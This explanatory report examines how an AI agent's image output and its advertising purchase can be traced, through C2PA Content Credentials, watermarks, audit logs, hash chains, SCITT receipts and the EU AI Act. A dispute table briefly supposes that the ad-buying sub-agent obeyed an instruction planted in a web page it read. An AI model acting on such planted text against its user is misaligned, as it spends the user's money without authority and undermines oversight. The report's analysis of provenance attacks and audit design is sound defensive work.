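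For Ana's banner, the result would depend on which image tool the campaign agent called, and might also depend on how the agent called it. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, and agents typically use such versions. The published tests involve ordinary posts, so they are only indirect evidence about advertisements, which platforms may process differently.

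TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes labels based on Content Credentials, labels based on invisible watermarks, and labels added by users. It can't be compared with Indicator's results without the number of AI-generated items that TikTok failed to label.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

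Credentials can be lost without a platform removing them. A screenshot contains the pixels but not the manifest. Recompressing the image or converting it to another format changes its bytes, so the hard binding fails even if the manifest is still there and the picture looks the same.

C2PA's remedy is a soft binding, which identifies the picture by its content instead of its exact bytes. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern that the image tool hides in the pixels and that can contain a reference to the manifest. The other is a fingerprint, a value that software computes from the picture's features so that near-identical copies match. Example Images could store the first manifest in an online repository. Anyone with a screenshot of the banner could then read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest.

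An employee who crops an image can make its watermark undetectable, though. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's watermark on 40 images from its Muse Image generator. Meta's detection tool recognised every original but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to The Indian Express' *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. This small test of one generator doesn't establish how well other watermarks survive cropping.

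A soft binding can also lead to the wrong manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attack in which someone forges a watermark so that the detector reads a different image's valid identifier. Attackers can also alter a picture until its fingerprint matches that of another picture, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). A manifest recovered through a soft binding is therefore weaker evidence than one whose hard binding matches.

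Credentials are easily lost, so a missing manifest isn't evidence that an image is a real photograph or that anyone meant to deceive. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests that there is good reason to investigate when a watermark and a manifest conflict, for example when the watermark comes from an AI generator but the manifest describes a photograph.

### False statements and stolen keys

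C2PA says its credentials don't establish whether the recorded history is true. If the employee took a screenshot of Ana's image and declared it a human drawing in an editor that accepted the declaration, the new manifest could pass all the validator's checks.

A trustworthy signing device doesn't fully prevent this either. Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues ran the image through two validators from C2PA's list of conforming products. Adobe's validator reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither reported that the certificate had been revoked.

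The researchers, from the company Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, trace this to the specification, which makes checking for revoked certificates optional. C2PA recommends that signers include proof of the certificate's status at the time of signing. But this doesn't help when a thief signs with a stolen key before anyone notices the theft, because the certificate has not yet been revoked.

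If someone stole Example Images' signing key in December, every manifest signed with it would become doubtful unless a time-stamp showed that the manifest predated the theft. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without invalidating the signature. An attacker could therefore give Ana's genuine November image a January time-stamp and make it look like a possible forgery.

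They report several other weaknesses:

- On a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, they changed the location to a false one, and a conforming validator didn't detect it. The phone had left the location out of the hash.
- An image that Arizona's Secretary of State published in a pilot project was valid in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. C2PA's answer to expiring certificates is to add a trusted time-stamp in time, but many publishers may not know that they have to.
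- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining source code.

C2PA describes its conformance programme more favourably, saying that it holds makers accountable and allows for third-party testing. That description dates from September 2025, before the analysis. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The credentials seem good enough for a harmless advertising banner, since few people would gain from forging them. An auditor who needs to prove who made a disputed image should look for other evidence as well.

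### What the EU AI Act requires

Two rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act could apply to Ana's image. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative AI system, here Example Images, to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, here example.com, to tell people when it publishes a deepfake or AI-generated text meant to inform them on matters of public interest. An invented bicycle on an invented road probably wouldn't count as a deepfake, but a realistic picture of a real cyclist might.

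These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley notes.

The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. According to the Commission, other companies have to convince the market surveillance authorities, case by case, that their own measures are adequate.

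The Act asks for marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The code's position, as DLA Piper (2026) summarises it, is that no single technique achieves all four for content that may spread online. For most content it therefore expects at least two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description of the signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it. (IPTC has some interest in this reading, since C2PA uses its vocabulary for source types.)

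So Content Credentials alone don't satisfy the code. Example Images would have to add a watermark and give the public a free way to detect its marks. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems interoperable, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool.

The code also asks signatories to keep existing marks when their AI systems transform someone else's content, as far as technically feasible. That would protect the first manifest if the campaign agent sent the image through a second AI tool. But the marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, not to every program or platform that handles the image afterwards, so the banner could reach the public without its credentials even if Example Images complied fully.

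### Orders, payments and database changes

Most of what Ana's agents do produces no media file:

| What the agents produce | Do Content Credentials help? |
|---|---|
| The advertising image | Yes, as long as the manifest or watermark survives |
| A PDF report on the campaign | Yes, and they can mark the AI-written paragraphs |
| The advertisement's text | Only if the manifest stays with the text |
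| The 1,800-euro order to the platform | No |
| The reservation with the budget service | No |
| The payment | No |
| A change to a customer database | No |

C2PA designed the format for content that people look at, listen to or read, and its later audience may have no connection to its maker. An order is a message from one program to another, and the platform needs an access token or a payment mandate to tell who authorized it. If the platform attached Content Credentials to a PDF invoice, they would help show that the invoice was genuine, but not that Ana had agreed to the purchase.

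Even for the image, an outsider can trace the credentials only to Example Images and the maker of the editing program. If the banner were defamatory, Example Images might be able to find the customer account behind the request. Only example.com's records could show which agent had used the account, and for whom.

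## Can the records be trusted and joined into one account?

Suppose the advertising platform sends example.com an invoice for the 1,800-euro order at the obscure site, and Ana says that she never authorized it. Both companies have records of the order, and someone has to decide whether those records support her. Her statement could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence:

| What Ana may mean | Evidence to look for |
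|---|---|
| Someone else used her account. | The authorization server's record of the login, with the time, method and device |
| She started the agents but never asked for this site. | Her request to the campaign agent, and the limits in the token or mandate |
| She approved a prompt on her phone, but it showed a different order. | A copy of the text that the phone displayed |
| The sub-agent followed someone else's instruction. | The text of the web page that the model received |

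### The audit record for the order

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires seven items in every audit record. The table shows their values for this order, with two items split because their parts come from different places.

| Item | Entry for this order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `spiffe://example.com/marketing/ad-buyer` | The workload credential, and `client_id` or `act` in the access token |
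| Delegating user | `ana@example.com` | `sub` in the access token |
| Resource | `https://ads.example.net/orders` | `aud` in the access token, or `locations` in the authorization details |
| Action requested | Create an order for 1,800 euros | `actions` and `amount` in the authorization details |
| Decision | Allowed | **No standard field** |
| Time | 14:00:18 UTC, 4 November 2026 | The start time of the span |
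| Correlation identifier | `7c1e4b0a...` | The trace identifier or, inside one company, the transaction token's identifier |
| Posture or risk state | Image hash matched at the last renewal | **No standard field** |
| Revocation and cause | None at the time of the order | A CAEP event, if the companies exchange them |

None of the standards in the earlier sections has a field for the decision, so the service that makes the decision records it in its own format. The posture entry varies even more, because Kasselman and colleagues prescribe neither the evidence nor its format. One company might write "healthy" and another an image hash. The check may also have happened when the sub-agent last renewed its credential, up to an hour before the order.

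None of the seven items covers approval, which is the worst omission for Ana's dispute. The record lists `ana@example.com` as the delegating user whether she confirmed this order on her phone, gave a general permission that morning, or never saw a request because an administrator had assigned the access. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorization, and these seven items alone wouldn't do that. Example.com could add the request number of the approval on Ana's phone and a hash of the text she saw.

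### Two companies, two records

The platform has its own record of the same order. With content capture on in example.com's traces, the two compare as follows:

| Question | Example.com's record | The platform's record |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed the order? | The ad-buying sub-agent, for Ana | A registered client, for "user 7731" |
| What was the order? | The site and price that the sub-agent sent | The site and price that the platform received |
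| Did Ana approve it? | The authorization server's log | Only the approved details in the token, if any |
| Why this site? | The page text and the model's output | Nothing |
| Did it go through? | The tool's reply | The order, the advertisement's delivery and the invoice |

The two companies also have opposing interests, because Example.com would rather not pay and the platform wants to be paid. Where their records agree, they are therefore stronger evidence than either would be alone.

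If example.com's log records an order for 180 euros and the platform's log records one for 1,800, ordinary logs can't settle which is right. A signed request can settle it if the signature covers a hash of the content, because the platform can keep the request and show that the sub-agent's key signed an order for 1,800. A signed response would protect example.com in the same way if the platform later changed its account of what it had accepted.

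### Separate names for one agent

Before anyone can compare the records, they have to establish that the records are about the same agent and the same order. Every standard has its own names:

| Record | Name in it | What the name identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Workload credential | `spiffe://example.com/marketing/ad-buyer` | A program that matched a registration entry |
| The platform's access token | `client-58213` | A client registered with the platform's authorization server |
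| Trace | `ad-buyer` | Whatever the developer chose to call the agent |
| Bill of materials | `urn:uuid:3e671687...` | The list itself, not the agent |
| Content Credentials | Example Images | The company whose tool made the image |

No common standard links these names. An investigator can instead match the records by time and amount, which works if the platform received only one 1,800-euro order from example.com that minute. It fails if the company's agents buy hundreds of identical 50-euro packages an hour, or if the two companies' clocks differ by a few seconds.

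Example.com can link some of the records itself. Under the AIMS draft, the access token's `client_id` is the agent's identity, so inside the company it can match the workload identifier. Services can write the caller's verified identifier into their own spans. The hash of the sub-agent's program can connect its registration entry, build record and bill of materials, if the bill of materials includes the hash and someone recorded which hash was in use on 4 November. Example.com could also store the advertising image's hash with the tool call that produced the image.

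Tokens offer a way across the company boundary. Resource servers should log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, so that nobody can steal a usable credential from the log. The same hash can join two records. When the sub-agent crossed to the platform, it exchanged Ana's token for a signed grant and the grant for a new token. If everyone logged the hash of what they received and issued, the records would overlap:

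```
example.com's authorization server:
    received hash(Ana's token)    issued hash(grant)
platform's authorization server:
    received hash(grant)          issued hash(new token)
platform's ordering service:
    received hash(new token)      created order 88121
```

An investigator could then start from the invoice and follow the hashes back to Ana's token. The grant matters most because both companies' servers handle it. But the seven items include none of these hashes, and the path breaks if even one server fails to log them.

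### Proposals for joining the records

Several groups and individuals have proposed standard links:

| Proposal | What it would join | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens | The user, the transaction's details and an identifier for it, inside one company | Draft of the IETF's OAuth group |
| A hash of the transaction token in the workload's proof | The program's key and the transaction | Part of a draft of the IETF's WIMSE group |
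| Workload Authorization Grant | A stable agent identifier and another company's access token | Individual draft, August 2026 |
| Cross-Principal Transaction ID | One transaction across several parties | Individual proposal, July 2026 |
| Authorization receipts | An action and a person's authorization for it | Individual drafts, July 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry Correlation Extension for Agent Action Capsules | A signed record of an action and its trace | Individual draft, October 2026 |

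The proof with a hash is the simplest of these. The sub-agent can include the transaction token's hash when it signs its short proof of possession, which gives the recipient evidence that this program presented this transaction. Brian Campbell told the WIMSE group in July that he wanted to add an example with a transaction token to the draft. The method works best inside one company because transaction tokens mostly stay within one trust domain.

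Carleton's grant is for calls to other companies. The platform that hosts the agent signs a grant containing the agent's permanent identifier, and the agent presents it to the authorization server for the service it wants to use. That server has to establish trust in the platform only once, using the platform's published keys. In principle, both companies could then log the agent under the same identifier.

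Other proposals have had little discussion. According to the IETF's notes of that July meeting, Tom Sato presented the cross-principal identifier and offered to contribute to related work, but the notes contain no decision on it. The receipts drafts' author was on the agenda but didn't appear.

A company could also copy the trace identifier into a signed transaction token, which would protect the identifier against changes in transit. OWASP's work on agent observability does not yet include a bill of materials that points to the other records. Its example bill of materials identifies a finance agent as `urn:agent:finance-summary-agent` and links to the agent's A2A card, but has no workload identifier, OAuth client ID, trace attribute or serial number of its own.

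The list of names above partly supports Lombardo's view that the industry only needs to assemble existing standards, because every record already has an identifier. But there is no rule for which identifiers each record must repeat from the others, and companies can't agree on one without some kind of standard. According to the minutes of a March side meeting on agent security, participants wanted authentication and authorization context to be preserved across company boundaries "when necessary", with attention to privacy. They agreed to map existing standards to agent scenarios.

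### What a hash chain detects

Joined records are of little use if example.com could have rewritten them after Ana complained. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident audit records but don't specify a method. A common one is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

```
entry 1  13:59:36  task started for ana@example.com
                   H1 = hash(entry 1)
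entry 2  14:00:10  budget service reserved 1,800 euros
                   H2 = hash(entry 2 + H1)
entry 3  14:00:18  ad-buyer ordered space for 1,800 euros
                   H3 = hash(entry 3 + H2)
```

To check the log, an auditor computes the three hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. The result depends on what someone did to the log:

| Interference | Does the check reveal it? |
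|---|---|
| Someone changes 1,800 to 180 in entry 2. | Yes. The entry no longer produces H2. |
| Someone removes entry 2. | Yes. Entries 1 and 3 don't produce H3. |
| Someone removes entry 3 and H3. | Only if the auditor has H3 from elsewhere |
| Someone changes entry 2 and recomputes H2 and H3. | Only if the auditor has the old H3 from elsewhere |
| A program logs an approval that Ana never gave. | No |
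| A program places an order without logging it. | No |

Anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute the chain, so a chain that only example.com holds gives weak protection against example.com itself. To fix this, example.com can regularly send the latest hash to a witness outside the company, who stores it with the time. The witness learns nothing about the order from H3. If example.com sends a hash every ten minutes, an employee has at most ten minutes to rewrite an entry before the witness holds a hash that would reveal the change. It should send one even when nothing has happened, so that a missing hash is a warning.

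The platform could act as a witness with almost no extra work. The sub-agent would include the latest hash, here H2, in its signed order, and the platform would store it with the order. Example.com then couldn't change entry 1 or 2 without contradicting the copy held by the platform, the other party to the dispute.

Witnesses can't help with the last two rows of the table, because a false entry still has a valid hash and an unlogged order has no hash to check. As with missing spans, an auditor can find unlogged orders by comparing the log with outside records, such as the platform's invoices.

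### Registering records with an outside service

A private arrangement with a witness works for one pair of companies. For wider use, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define a standard form of outside record. The architecture's short name is SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It generalises the kind of public log that Sigstore runs for signatures on models. For Ana's order, it would work as follows:

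1. Example.com's logging service puts the audit record, or only its hash, into a statement. It adds identifiers for itself (the issuer) and for the order (the subject), and signs the result.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature, the required fields and its own registration policy, which determines what it accepts.
4. It adds the statement to an append-only record.
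5. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the record contains the statement.

Anyone who has the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check the proof without contacting the service. The service must show everyone the same sequence of entries. It must also register its own policies so that an auditor can repeat the checks under the rules in force at the time.

In the dispute, the registration time would be the most useful part. If the service registered the record two seconds after the order, example.com can't have invented it when Ana complained a month later. A record that example.com registered after the complaint would prove very little. The order of entries doesn't establish the order of signing, since issuers may have signed the statements in a different order.

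Birkholz and colleagues note that an issuer can register a false statement, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced it. An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others. They therefore advise recipients not to accept a statement without a receipt from a transparency service the recipients trust. The platform could apply this advice by refusing any order without a receipt. This would block unlogged orders at this platform, but every purchase would depend on the transparency service being available.

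How far a receipt can be trusted also depends on who runs the service that issues it. The architecture allows example.com to run its own service, but its receipts would then give the platform little assurance. If a service's signing key is stolen, the service may also roll its record back to before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This is a sensible way to recover, but companies should keep copies of their statements and old receipts in case a rollback removes genuine entries.

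The architecture became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page shows how far the rest had got by late November:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Interfaces for submitting statements and getting receipts | Approved and in editing for publication as an RFC |
| One format for receipts | On the agenda for an approval decision on 17 December |
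| A second format for receipts | New working-group draft of 21 November |

For simplicity, Birkholz and colleagues limit their use cases to software supply chains, such as build records and bills of materials. Applying the architecture to an agent's purchases requires a further specification of what a statement must contain, and many people are trying to write one. The IETF page lists 39 related documents besides the working group's own, and 15 have "agent" in the title. They include "Action Receipts", "Action Capsules", an "Open Action Record" and "Agent Execution Evidence". Judging by their titles, several would serve much the same purpose. All 15 are individual drafts, and one is a notice that its author has stopped work on the draft.

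The list doesn't show which drafts have working implementations. A good test of any such system would be to give investigators fifty disputed orders from two companies, with some records altered or missing, and count how many orders they trace to the right authorization.

### What a signature proves about Ana

Non-repudiation, which leaves a party unable to credibly deny an action, is a stronger claim than tamper evidence. It depends on what the record proved in the first place, not only on whether anyone changed it later. Ana's order may have several signatures behind it:

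| Signature | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent's, on the order | The sub-agent's key signed this order. | Whether Ana wanted it |
| The authorization server's, on her ID token | The server recorded an approval from Ana's account. | What her phone displayed |
| Her passkey's, on the phone | Someone unlocked the key on her phone. | Whether it was Ana, and whether she read the order |

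A passkey normally signs a random value from the server, not the text of the order. The signature is therefore good evidence of a login, but the server's own log links that login to 1,800 euros and a particular site. The server can strengthen that link by including a hash of the displayed text in the value the passkey signs, and by keeping a copy of the text. Even then, nobody can prove that she read the text. She may have tapped "approve" in a hurry, or mistaken the site's name for that of a cycling magazine.

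In SCITT, a signed statement is "non-repudiable" for its issuer. If example.com registers the statement "Ana approved this order", the company can't credibly deny making the statement, but Ana can still say it is false. The signature could even hurt example.com, because the platform can now hold the company to its own account of events.

So Ana could be telling the truth even if every signature is valid and nobody has altered a log. The records can narrow the dispute to what she saw and understood. Who pays for the advertisement then depends on the companies' contract and the applicable law.

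### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the period of each use and the people who verified a match.

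The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Buying advertising isn't normally on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but placing targeted job advertisements is. If Ana's campaign were to recruit staff, using agents built for that purpose, Article 12 could well apply.

Under the Digital Omnibus of 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

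Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, and it doesn't require a log to identify the person who delegated a task to an agent. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to resolve Ana's dispute.

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) sets out common logging capabilities and requirements, and a model for the information in a log. Companies are supposed to use it with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the logging standard had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO has since listed it as under publication, and the final production steps take up to seven weeks.

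The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the ISO text and adapts it to the Act. According to Smith, the international group does the technical work, and the European standard maps that work to the Act's requirements so that companies that follow the standard can be presumed to comply.

According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft separates changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or surroundings. Companies would use risk management to choose which events to log. A company could log an agent's delegations and approvals, but it might decide to leave them out.

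CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* entry gives 28 May 2026 as the start of the public enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If the standard is published on time, companies would have about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

### How long to keep the records

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The AIMS draft leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy. In the Medicare case, the agency learned of the access 12 weeks after it happened, so a six-month retention period would have been long enough but a 60-day one would not.

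Keeping records for a long time conflicts with privacy, since a complete account of Ana's order contains her messages, her login times and perhaps her customers' names. Kasselman and colleagues prefer random-looking tokens, which services look up at the authorization server, when a token would otherwise reveal too much. The log then contains little about Ana, but its readers can interpret the token's hash only while the authorization server keeps its record of what the token stood for, and the server might delete that record when the token expires.

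An append-only record makes the conflict worse, because its operator can't remove Ana's details later. SCITT allows a service to store only a hash, so example.com can register the hash and delete the audit record when its retention period ends. But a hash of a short, predictable record isn't anonymous, because someone who suspects that Ana ordered 1,800 euros of advertising at 14:00:18 can hash that guess and compare the results. Example.com can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, then deleting the value along with the record. The pattern of entries can still reveal details such as how often the company's agents buy.

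Keeping different parts of the evidence for different periods probably makes sense. The audit record is small and fairly harmless, so example.com could keep it for as long as the platform can send or dispute an invoice. The captured prompts and web pages are far more sensitive, so example.com could delete them after six months unless someone has challenged the order. If the audit record includes their hash, an auditor can confirm that a preserved copy is the original. The table that connects "user 7731" to Ana must last as long as the audit record, because without it the platform's half of the evidence can't be linked to a person.
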